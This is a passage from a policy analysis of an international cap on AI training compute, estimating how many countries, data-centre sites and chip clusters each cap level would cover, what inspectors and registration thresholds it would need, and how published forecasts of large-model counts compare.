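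*Trends in AI Supercomputers* argues that its dataset is broadly representative despite the gaps. I think the US share is more likely to be too low than too high, because the dataset missed nearly all of Google's own chips, and Google is the world's largest owner of AI computing power. Epoch AI's later figures also suggest that 15% is too high for China, since Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's total at the end of 2025. But the two figures are for different dates, and the 15% counts chips in China while the 5% counts chips that Chinese companies own.

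Epoch AI's newer database can't supply better shares yet, because it began with American sites and is still adding foreign ones. It does show how concentrated the large sites are within the United States. Texas has 15 of the 99, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each.

The number of host states matters for a treaty, as well as their shares of the world's chips, because a state with 1% of those chips can still host a banned run. Combining Epoch AI's sites, the State of AI Report's clusters and the CNAS list gives a minimum for each level.

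| 90-day run, efficient case | Host states with at least one known site | Which |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | at least 24, counting Taiwan | the eight below, plus Denmark, France, Iceland, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom |
| 10^26 FLOP | at least 8 | Armenia, Australia, China, Germany, Malaysia, Norway, Portugal and the United States |
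| 10^27 FLOP | 2 | Malaysia and the United States |

I left out machines that have only been announced or are still being installed. France would join the second row when Mistral finishes a cluster of 13,800 GB300s south of Paris, and the United Arab Emirates would join it when OpenAI's partners finish installing 35,000 GB300s there. Canada narrowly misses the first row, because the largest cluster known to be running there has 504 B200s, or about 1,275 H100e.

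China's absence from the last row depends on the choice of 90 days. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 143 days, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have 141,000 H100e by early 2028, enough to reach that total in under 90 days. China may also have larger sites that outsiders haven't found.

Malaysia is included because of a single site, DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, which Epoch AI puts at 473 MW. The site would hold well over 129,000 H100e if it used H100s or newer chips from Nvidia's main range, but fewer than that if it used H20s, as Alibaba does at Zhangbei.

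Counts based on cloud computing give similar results at the lower levels. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) sorts countries into three groups by the AI chips available for rent in the largest cloud companies' regions. "Compute North" countries have chips suitable for training, "Compute South" countries have chips better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Desert" countries have none. Research from the Oxford Internet Institute, which Deloitte quotes, found 34 countries with public AI compute, 24 of them with training-level chips.

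This number is also 24 only by coincidence. The Oxford count covers chips that anyone can rent, so it would miss a national supercomputer or a drug company's private cluster. A full list of states for a cap of 10^24 would need to cover both rentable and private chips, and would probably include more than 34 states, since 130 H100s cost only about $4 million.

More states are preparing to host AI data centres. CNAS tracks 185 government-backed AI projects, and about 109 (59%) involve infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2024. The projects vary widely in scale. The Abu Dhabi government's cloud has more than 4,000 Blackwell chips, while an addition to a French supercomputer in Montpellier has 112 AMD chips and uses 37 kilowatts. The ten biggest spenders account for about 90%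 of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. So most countries on the CNAS list will probably host sites that matter for a cap of 10^24 or 10^25 but not for one of 10^27.

### The host, the owner and the developer

A state can be connected to a training run because the chips are on its territory, one of its companies owns them, or one of its companies trains the model. A cluster in Sines, Portugal, has more than 12,600 GB300s, equivalent to about 32,000 H100s. Nscale, a British company, owns the chips and rents them to Microsoft, an American company. If Microsoft used them all for 90 days, it could train a model using up to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

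Under a cap of 10^26, inspectors would need Portugal's permission to enter the data centre. Britain could compel Nscale to hand over its records of who used the chips, and the United States could order Microsoft to stop. A list of host states would include Portugal and a list of developers' home countries would include the United States, but neither would include Britain.

Foreign companies commonly run data centres. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and recorded each operator's nationality. They conclude that building data centres at home doesn't guarantee a country control over them if foreign entities run them. According to Oxford figures that Deloitte quotes, US and Chinese companies manage 90% of all AI compute. This figure measures who runs the chips, while the 90% in CNAS's report measures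 where they are located.

*人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), a paper from researchers at Oxford and Aalto University, also considers the nationality of the chip designer. By that measure, almost every host state depends on the United States. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks, and US firms also make servers or provide cloud software for most of them.

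Whether data centres are counted by location, owner or user matters most for China, because location understates what Chinese developers can use. ByteDance, for example, rents chips in Malaysia from Aolani Cloud. Those chips are assigned to Malaysia if counted by location, to Aolani's home country if counted by owner, and to China only if counted by user. Users are the hardest to identify, and Epoch AI says that the arrangement for any given data centre is often secret.

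The safest approach for a negotiator is to list, for each large site, the state that hosts it and the home states of the companies that own and use it, then ask every listed state to sign. For sites capable of a 10^27 FLOP training run, this may add few countries, because American companies own and use most of the known ones. At 10^25 FLOP, it could add states that host no such sites but whose companies own or rent chips abroad.

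### Training runs that use several sites

Counting sites relies on the assumption that each training run takes place at one site, but developers are increasingly able to spread a run over several. In *Data Centers 2026*, datacenterrichness says the industry is increasingly focused on being able to train across multiple buildings and campuses, and gives Google's clusters around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio, as examples. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* predicts that electricity shortages will push more companies to do this.

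The number of sites depends on where the counter draws the boundary. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data centre if they have the same owner or operator and are less than about 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. Its mid-2026 list had separate entries for Google Columbus and Google New Albany, though New Albany is a suburb of Columbus. SemiAnalysis groups Google's Columbus-area sites together and puts them at over 1 GW, about half of it for AI. If Google can train one model across all of these sites, they are a single facility for the purposes of a cap.

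Split runs also make the count at high caps too low. If a developer rented three sites with 45,000 H100e each and connected them well enough to work as one, it would have 135,000 H100e, enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, but none of the three would be on the list of sites that can do such a run alone. The sites could also be in three countries, each hosting only a third of the run. If developers could divide a run among ten sites without losing speed, every site with at least 12,900 H100e would matter under a cap of 10^27. The known list would grow from about 30 sites to nearly 100, and the ceiling on the count would rise from 180 to about 1,650.

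Links between distant sites are slower than links inside a building, so a training run split across sites would be somewhat slower. A developer would therefore probably choose a few large sites over many small ones, which keeps the true number closer to 30 than to 100 for now.

Several users can also share one site, which causes the opposite error. Colossus 2 has enough chips for 11 efficient runs of 10^27 FLOP at once, and its owner, SpaceXAI, rents parts of it to Google, Anthropic and Reflection. A count of sites would record one facility, although anyone looking for possible violations would have to track four companies.

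Satellite images show how many cooling fans a building has, but not which other buildings its chips exchange data with or how many customers share the chips. To count the facilities a single run could use, inspectors would need network plans and rental contracts from the owners.

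## What each cap level asks of inspectors and enforcers

A training cap limits FLOP, but inspectors can only check chips. They therefore also need a minimum cluster size to monitor, which the cap largely determines. They have to know where a cluster is if it could pass the cap in a time that a developer might tolerate, but they can ignore one that would need fifty years.

smallest cluster worth watching = cap ÷ (FLOP per chip per day × longest plausible run in days)

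An H100 in the efficient case delivers about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP a day. For a given run length, cutting the cap tenfold also cuts the size of the smallest cluster that could exceed it tenfold. Smaller clusters are more numerous and harder to find.

### From a cap to a cluster threshold

In an appendix on finding chips, Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters would take to reach their proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100e would take 1.2 days, 1,000 about 12 days, 100 would take 117 days, 16 two years, and a single H100 32 years. These times rise in proportion to the cap.

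| Cluster | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 3 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 10,000 H100e | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 100 H100e | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | 320 years |
| 16 H100e | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |

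All of these are for the efficient case. A typical developer would take about three times as long.

The draft's registration threshold of 16 H100e comes partly from the first column. Someone with 16 undeclared chips could reach the 10^22 FLOP threshold for monitored runs in about a week, but would need two years to reach the cap, which would make a banned run impractical. The thresholds below apply the same two-year margin to other caps and are shown alongside some of the clusters from the State of AI Report's list.

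| Cap | Registration threshold with a two-year margin | Clusters near the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 1.6 H100e | Australia's Gadi (5 H100e) is above it |
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100e | Gadi is below it, Sweden's Berzelius (240) well above |
| 10^25 FLOP | 160 H100e | Berzelius and Singapore's ASPIRE 2A+ (320) are above it |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,600 H100e | Denmark's Gefion (1,500) is just below it, Eli Lilly (2,600) above |
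| 10^27 FLOP | 16,000 H100e | Jane Street (10,200) is below it, Germany's JUPITER (23,500) above |

A two-year training run would be less absurd under a working treaty than it sounds today. If the treaty caps training compute and also restricts research into better training methods, as Scher and colleagues' draft does, a model that took two years to train could still be ahead of every legally trained model when the run ended. A drafter who thinks nobody would wait longer than 90 days could set each threshold about eight times higher.

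The draft caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its main cap. Sixteen H100s reach that in 73 days, so a small group could break the post-training rule without owning enough chips to have to register. To keep the same two-year margin for post-training, the draft would have to require registration for as few as two H100s.

### Which methods work at which size

Scher and colleagues rate how useful eleven methods of finding chips are at each cluster size. This table gives their ratings of eight methods for a government searching its own territory.

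| Method | 10,000 H100e and above | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | very useful | somewhat | no | no |
| Electricity data | somewhat | no | no | no |
| Mandatory reporting | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Sales records | very useful | very useful | somewhat | somewhat |
| Physical inspection | very useful | very useful | very useful | somewhat |
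| Interviews with staff and suppliers | very useful | very useful | very useful | somewhat |
| Paying owners to hand over or move chips | no | somewhat | very useful | very useful |
| Sting operations | no | no | very useful | very useful |

Inspectors can find large sites with satellites and electricity data because chips use so much power. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts before counting cooling and the rest of the servers. A site like that has a large footprint and an unusual heat signature. Burying the power lines would do little to hide it, since the digging would take a long time and be visible from above. Inspectors could also visit other buildings with similar power use, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody is hiding AI chips there.

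A hundred H100s draw 70 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building can supply, so a government has to find them through records and interviews. It can require owners to report their chips, then compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell. It can also interview the technicians who install cooling systems.

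Mandatory reporting gets the top rating at every size down to 16 chips, but it only works for owners who are willing to report. The checks on unwilling owners are weaker at 16 chips than at 1,000. Scher and colleagues expect data centres of 100,000 chips to be easy to find and those of 10,000 to be probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and think finding them may become quite difficult below 100.

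A lower cap would give inspectors many more possible clusters of smuggled chips to search for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Under a cap of 10^27, those chips could fill at most seven clusters able to break the cap in 90 days, each large enough to see from orbit. Under a cap of 10^24, they could fill about 770 to 7,700 clusters able to break the cap in the same time.

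A government also has to convince other governments that it has found everything. Foreign inspectors can use satellite images as effectively as the host can, and the draft rates electricity data as more useful to them than to the host, partly because states will share it more readily than other intelligence. But foreign inspectors can't run sting operations in the host country and can hold only limited interviews there.

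A violation of a high cap would be hard to carry out without the host government's knowledge, so other states mainly have to judge whether that government is honest. Under a low cap, they also have to judge whether it is competent, because a government acting in good faith could easily miss a few dozen chips.

### How the draft handles large numbers of clusters

The current draft counts a set of chips as a cluster if it exceeds 16 H100e of computing speed or 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the combined memory of 16 H100s. The appendix on finding chips still gives a narrower definition, based on computing speed alone.

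The memory test matters for slow chips with a lot of memory. If a chip had a tenth of an H100's speed and the same 80 gigabytes of memory, an owner could keep 160 of them unregistered under the speed test but only 16 under the memory test. Scher and colleagues added the memory test to stop people from training one model across several small sets of chips that each fall below the threshold.

Chips belong to the same cluster if they share a physical location, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if someone has networked them to work together. Three servers with eight H100s each count as a cluster if they are in the same building, even if three departments own them and have never connected them. Two such servers don't count, because a cluster must have more than 16 H100s.

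A list of every cluster this size would be very long, so the draft would shorten it by requiring chips to be moved. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100e can mostly stay where they are, once inspectors have fitted cameras and tamper-proof equipment. Clusters below 1,000 H100e have to move into a manageable number of secure sites, but their owners still own the chips and use them remotely. The draft gives no firm rule for clusters between 1,000 and 10,000 H100e, but any site that inspectors can't secure would have to give up its chips.

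Governments must keep chips in few enough places that monitoring is feasible, and the treaty body can order them to consolidate further. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

The search starts with the largest clusters:

1. On day 1, inspectors go to every site above 10,000 H100e and watch for anyone moving chips out.
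2. By day 10, authorities have found and begun monitoring every cluster above 1,000.
3. By day 100, they have done the same for every cluster above 100.
4. By the end of year 2, they have found the rest, down to 16.

This order secures most of the computing power quickly, although it leaves most of the clusters until last. Scher and colleagues show this by fitting a power-law curve to the data from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The illustrative power law used earlier for site counts has a lower exponent but gives a similar result. It puts about three-quarters of the computing power in sites above 12,900 H100e, which are fewer than 1% of all clusters above 13 H100e.

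The timetable conflicts with the draft's articles, which give each country 120 days to locate, list and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100e. If the appendix is right that the smallest clusters take two years to find, nearly every country would miss the deadline and be in breach. Negotiators would need to write the longer schedule into the treaty or raise the threshold to around 100 H100e.

With a cap of 10^27 and a threshold of 16,000, the search would be nearly complete on day 1.

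### Is sixteen too low?

One reader of the draft objected that 16 H100s is far stricter than it needs to be. The reader started from the largest known training run, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and assumed 50% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (0.5 × 16 × 10^15) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or about 1,980 years

The reader argued that the threshold could safely be higher because runs of that size haven't caused a catastrophe. If better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of ten, and people wanted 50 years of margin, about 64 H100s could stay unregistered.

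The calculation that supports 16 has the same form but different inputs. It aims at the draft's cap of 10^24, not the frontier, and assumes 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is twice as fast:

10^24 ÷ (0.5 × 16 × 2 × 10^15) = 6.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years

The answers differ by a factor of about 1,000. The target accounts for a factor of 500 and the number format for a factor of two, so the two sides disagree mostly about the cap and only slightly about chip speed. Anyone who accepts a cap of 10^24 has a good reason to reject a cluster threshold of 64 H100s, because that many would pass the cap in six months. Anyone who thinks today's frontier models are safe enough to repeat would want a higher cap, and therefore a higher cluster threshold.

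A set of 16 H100s also lacks the memory to train a frontier-size model. This gives some extra protection against a copy of today's largest models, but much less against the smaller models that a 10^24 run would produce.

The stronger objection to the 16 H100e threshold is that a cluster of this size "probably isn't reliably monitorable", as MIRI concedes, though it thinks a 730-day run might be detected. MIRI also accepts that 100,000 chips on a 10^26 run are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips on a 10^24 run, but says it chose not to give this difference much weight. Scher and colleagues even consider lowering the threshold to 8 H100e if 16 proves too loose.

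A rule that inspectors can't fully enforce may still be useful. Most universities and companies would comply with a registration law, and the few that didn't would have to keep their violation secret for two years. But two rival governments might not accept such a threshold, since each would worry that the other had clusters it couldn't see.

Arms-control negotiators faced this problem in 1963, when they left underground nuclear tests out of the test-ban treaty because those tests were difficult to detect. If detection were the only concern, the comparable choice would be a cap of around 10^27, where every cluster worth monitoring is larger than 10,000 H100e.

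### What nuclear and chemical inspectors manage today

The closest model for this kind of inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Scher and colleagues count over 700 declared nuclear facilities under its monitoring. The IAEA reports that in 2024 its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 places. The count of places is higher because it includes locations outside nuclear facilities.

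Nuclear Engineering International reports that IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, or about 11 days per site. An opinion article in The Korea Times, *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), puts the number of inspectors at about 800. Each inspector would then average about 18 days in the field, so either most of the work happens elsewhere or the 800 includes people who seldom travel. The IAEA also relies heavily on equipment. It has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container or moved material.

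Chemical weapons inspectors had fewer sites to deal with. Countries declared 97 production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them. Inspections under an AI treaty would be harder to run because data centres would keep operating, so inspectors would have to keep going back.

Based on the earlier site counts, a cap of 10^27 would give inspectors at most about as many sites as there were chemical weapons plants. A cap of 10^26 would give them fewer than the 700 sites the IAEA handles, a cap of 10^25 more than 700, and a cap of 10^24 at least several times 700.

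Inspectors would also have less time to catch a violation at a low cap. Colossus 2, with about 1,475,000 H100e, could in principle perform 10^24 FLOP in 11 minutes. No developer could make good use of a million chips on such a small model, but even a hundredth of the site would finish in under a day. Inspectors who visited 11 days a year would almost certainly miss the run. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take the whole site about eight days, and most other sites weeks or months.

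The same problem affects enforcement. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft gives a government five days to respond to an inquiry about a suspected violation.

| Cap | Clusters that could finish a run within five days |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | above 2,300 H100e |
| 10^25 FLOP | above 23,000 H100e |
| 10^26 FLOP | above 230,000 H100e |
| 10^27 FLOP | above 2.3 million H100e, larger than any known site |

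With a cap of 10^27, other states could raise the alarm and get an answer while the run was still going. If the cap were 10^24, a mid-sized company's cluster could finish the run before the answer was due, so states could only punish the violation afterwards. The draft's penalties include extra monitoring, giving up hardware and sanctions, with military action as a last resort.

For this reason, Scher and colleagues want continuous monitoring at every declared site. They would use inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power use and network traffic, and would have operators declare what their chips are doing. The treaty body could rerun some of the declared work to check these declarations. It could also limit the speed of the links between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster links than running a finished model does, so a site with slow links could serve customers but not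 train.

### A staffing example

Suppose the treaty body wants one American and one Chinese inspector on duty at all hours at every site that could break the cap in 90 days. If each inspector works 1,700 of the year's 8,760 hours, each post requires about 5.2 people and each site about 10.3.

That standard is demanding, so the table also shows two lighter ones. One gives each site the IAEA's average of 11 field days a year. The other gives each site two resident inspectors working normal hours, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at every commercial nuclear plant. The number of sites is the lower of the two illustrative counts.

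| Cap | Sites | Field days a year at the IAEA's rate | Staff, two residents per site | Staff, two on duty at all hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 30 | 320 | 60 | 310 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 150 | 1,600 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 750 | 8,100 | 1,500 | 7,700 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 3,800 | 41,000 | 7,600 | 39,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 19,000 | 205,000 | 38,000 | 196,000 |

Under a 10^27 cap, even the most demanding standard needs fewer than 400 people, compared with the IAEA's 800. Under a 10^24 cap, the lightest standard needs about three times the IAEA's entire field effort and would probably be too light to work. The draft's threshold of 16 H100e would lengthen the list further, to about 16,000 clusters on the same curve.

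Consolidating small clusters into larger sites would greatly reduce these numbers. If every cluster between 130 and 1,290 H100e moved into one of the 750 larger sites, a cap of 10^24 would need 7,700 inspectors on duty around the clock, the same as a cap of 10^25. Moving every cluster below 12,900 H100e would cut the total to 1,500. Consolidation would therefore make a cap of 10^24 manageable for inspectors, if they can find the chips.

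Moving the chips would be expensive. On the same curve, the clusters between 130 and 1,290 H100e hold about 1.1 million H100e in total, which would need roughly a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, or more if the chips are old. Scher and colleagues recognise that governments might have to build more space before they could move all the chips.

If each inspector costs $250,000 a year including travel and support, 310 inspectors cost about $78 million a year and 39,000 cost $9.8 billion. The Korea Times reports a figure of roughly $250 million for the IAEA but does not make clear whether this is the agency's whole annual budget or only the 45% that the United States and China owe. If it is their share, the whole budget is about $560 million. In either case, the budget covers work on nuclear safety, medicine and agriculture as well as inspections.

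Even $9.8 billion is only a fifth of what OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026. Recruiting the staff might be harder than paying them, because some inspectors would have to read training code and judge whether it contains forbidden methods. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research.

Governments may also fail to pay what they owe. The IAEA's director general warned in June 2026 that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon. The Korea Times attributes the shortfall to late payment by wealthy members, including the United States and China. Scher and colleagues' draft would fund its inspectorate from contributions by members of its Executive Council, who at first would be only the United States and China.

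### Costs for universities and small firms

MIRI notes that 16 H100e is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university lab. Few individuals own that much hardware, so most hobbyists would be below the threshold, but many research groups, start-ups and hospitals would be above it.

A university with 24 H100s would have to supply the chips' location, serial numbers and network connections for a national register, which the government would update at least every 90 days. Because the cluster is smaller than 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chips would then have to be moved to a declared site. After that, nobody could transfer them without 14 days' notice and the treaty body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

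Training on 16 H100s for a week would also be enough to require approval, and renting that much computation would cost about $7,600 at the index price in the efficient case. An American and a Chinese inspector would have to approve the run in writing at the site, and flying them in could easily cost more than the run. The university could also use only techniques on an approved list, a serious restriction for a lab whose purpose is to try new ones.

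Scher and colleagues don't consider remote access too burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way. Their reasoning is fair for a start-up that would otherwise rent chips, but less convincing for a lab that studies the hardware itself or a hospital that wants to keep patient records on site.

These burdens depend almost entirely on the cap. Under a cap of 10^27 with a registration threshold of 16,000 H100e, the university wouldn't have to register anything. Under a cap of 10^25 with a threshold of 160 H100e, it would still be exempt, but a national research centre the size of Berzelius would have to register. Ordinary university departments would have to register only under a cap of 10^24 or lower.

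To reduce the burden, the treaty body could exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, by either allowing runs above the cap or presuming approval for smaller ones. These exemptions apply to training runs, so an exempt hospital would still have to register its chips. The treaty also allows lighter checks at sites that are unlikely to be used for AI or that are sensitive for national security. But Scher and colleagues warn that countries may see different rules for different sites as unfair, which could weaken support for the treaty.

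Cloud providers could do some of the checking. They already collect basic information about their customers' workloads, and one provider's records can cover thousands of small users. A university that rented all its chips would have no cluster to register. To catch training runs split between providers, each provider would still need to know who the customer was and how much computation it had used elsewhere.

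Tracking chips as factories make them would put most of the work on a few large companies. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from fabrication through packaging and sale to installation at a declared site. The most common type of advanced AI chip probably comes from only two or three plants, and two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips need. Governments would have to stop production at any plant that inspectors couldn't track.

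Tracking new chips does not cover the millions already sold. Scher and colleagues argue that new production will not soon make those older chips irrelevant, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. Their argument is strongest for a low cap, which 130 unmonitored chips could reach in a 90-day run. To reach a cap of 10^27, a violator would have to gather about a thousand times as many old chips in one place, or link several sites.

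Security features built into chips might eventually let inspectors monitor small clusters remotely, so that a university could keep its chips on campus. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop features that could withstand a capable government trying to cheat in secret. Retrofitting existing chips might take another one or two years. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft in 2025, they knew of no significant progress on such features since the estimate came out in 2024.

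## Keeping the count current as chips and methods improve

A count of developers, firms and sites starts to go out of date as soon as it is published. Chip makers sell more and faster chips each year, so more chip owners and renters can exceed any fixed compute threshold, and more developers do exceed it because they spend more on each training run. A regulator who wants a short list would raise the threshold. But better training methods let a developer build an equally capable model with less compute, so a government that wants to hold capability down would have to lower it. If a treaty leaves the threshold unchanged, the list will grow and the treaty will limit capability less each year.

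### How fast the inputs grow

Most of the rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which the institute updated in November 2026.

| What grows | Growth per year | Effect under a fixed cap |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | More owners and more sites above the line |
| Capacity of the largest single site | about 3.3 times | More sites that can break a high cap alone |
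| Compute of frontier language models | 5 times | More developers above the line |
| Cost of training those models | 3.5 times | Fewer firms can match the largest run |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5 times | More firms can afford a run of a given size |
| Length of frontier training runs | 1.4 times | Smaller clusters can reach the line |

The site figure is converted from Epoch AI's finding that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100e in September 2024, and Colossus 2 had about 1,475,000 in late November 2026, which is almost four doublings in 27 months. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. Unless someone builds a larger site first, the doubling time would lengthen to ten or eleven months.

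The number of sites a cap covers depends more on growth in chips than on the record. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. Suppose about 30 sites can now break a cap of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, and capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 over the next year. If owners built new sites in the same mix of sizes, 75 sites could break the cap. If they instead enlarged every existing site, the power law used earlier for site counts would give between 57 and 75. Either way, the number of sites covered by a fixed cap would roughly double in a year.

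As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford to rent enough for a large training run. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7.6 million in the efficient case. If rents fell as fast as chip performance per dollar rose, the same run would cost $5.1 million after one year and $2.3 million after three. But rents can also rise, as H100 contract prices did in the winter of 2025–26.

Longer training runs let smaller clusters reach a compute cap. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. A nine-month run needs a third as many chips as a 90-day run for the same compute, so 43,000 H100 equivalents would be enough for 10^27 FLOP.

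Some of these rates are already falling. The total computing power of chips sold grew about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown since then, though they are not statistically significant. Money may also become a limit, since Epoch AI found that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. For a few years, the leading developers can still increase their computing power faster than the world's chip stock grows by taking a larger share of it. After that, Epoch AI notes, their growth depends on how fast factories can make chips.

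### Epoch AI's forecast starts from the largest run

In May 2025 Epoch AI published a forecast of how many notable models (record-setting, influential or costly ones) would pass each compute level up to 2030. The method has four steps:

1. Project the largest training run of each year. Multiply the money spent on its hardware by the computing speed a dollar buys, and then by the length of the run. In the median scenario, spending on the hardware rises from about $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion in 2030. Runs start at 100 days and get longer.
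2. Take the historical spread of model sizes from 2010 to 2024, expressed as fractions of the largest run. A few models sit near the top and many sit far below it. Adjust the shape so that the expected number of models falls within a factor of ten of the largest.
3. Project how many notable models developers will release each year. The median scenario extends the past growth of 18% a year.
4. Draw that number of models at random from the adjusted spread and count how many exceed each level.

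Suppose the largest training run in some year uses 2 × 10^27 FLOP. A model drawn at 3% of that uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so it counts towards the 10^25 threshold but not the 10^26 threshold. A model drawn at 10% uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP and counts towards both.

Epoch AI ran the steps for three scenarios.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
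| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of those, within a factor of ten of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

At 10^27, the median scenario trails by about a year and passes 100 models by 2030. The aggressive scenario would need around 700 gigawatts for training alone, which matches the highest published forecast Epoch AI found for all AI power demand in 2030. Epoch AI calls that scenario plausible but unlikely.

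Epoch AI tested the method by withholding recent data. Predictions for 2024 based on data up to 2022 were off by five models on average across four compute levels, and those based on data up to 2019 were off by 8.5. For these tests, Epoch AI extended the past trend in training compute directly rather than deriving it from spending, so the results provide little evidence about whether the spending projections are sound.

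### Kumar and Manning divide up a total

Kumar and Manning published *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* a month earlier and worked from the other end. They began with all the compute the world would use for AI and shared it out among models:

1. Project total AI compute. Kumar and Manning had one estimate of growth at 3.4 times a year and another at 6.3. They gave the lower one three times the weight, which makes about 4.1.
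2. Set aside the part that trains released models. They used 40% for 2025 and 2026 and 30% for 2027 and 2028.
3. Give the largest run between 5% and 50% of that part.
4. Share out the compute by model size. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the total, and models in the next tenfold band used about 9%. The forecast keeps that pattern.
5. Fill each band with models of random size until its compute runs out, then count. Repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times with different random values.

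If developers use 10^28 FLOP on released models in a year and the largest run takes 20% of it, that run uses 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The top band covers models from 2 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP and accounts for 9 × 10^27 FLOP in total. A typical model in that band uses about 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so the band holds about 14 models. The next band down has a tenth of the compute and models a tenth of the size, so it also holds about 14.

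The table gives their median forecast of released models above each level, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| Level | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The two forecasts nearly agree for the end of 2026, with 24 and about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP. After that, Epoch AI's forecast rises faster, reaching 80 models by the start of 2028, about a year before Kumar and Manning's does. Epoch AI assumes spending on the largest training run will keep climbing steeply, while Kumar and Manning expect developers to devote a smaller share of their compute to training released models. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker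 evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

### Testing the forecasts in late 2026

Kumar and Manning's forecast of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP has matched the count so far. A straight line between their figures for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 gives 34 models in mid-2025, and Epoch AI had found 33. This was an easy test because about 30 of those models were already public when the forecast appeared. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's list still stopped at mid-2025, so nobody can yet check the forecast of 77 models for the end of 2026.

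The forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^26 look too high. At most three models are publicly known to be above that level. A count of three would be at the very bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025 and well below their interval for the end of 2026. Even Epoch AI's conservative scenario has about ten by the start of 2027.

Secrecy explains part of the gap. The five largest developers could each train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP using a tenth of their chips, so some of their recent models probably used that much. Nobody outside those companies can tell whether there are five such models or twenty-five.

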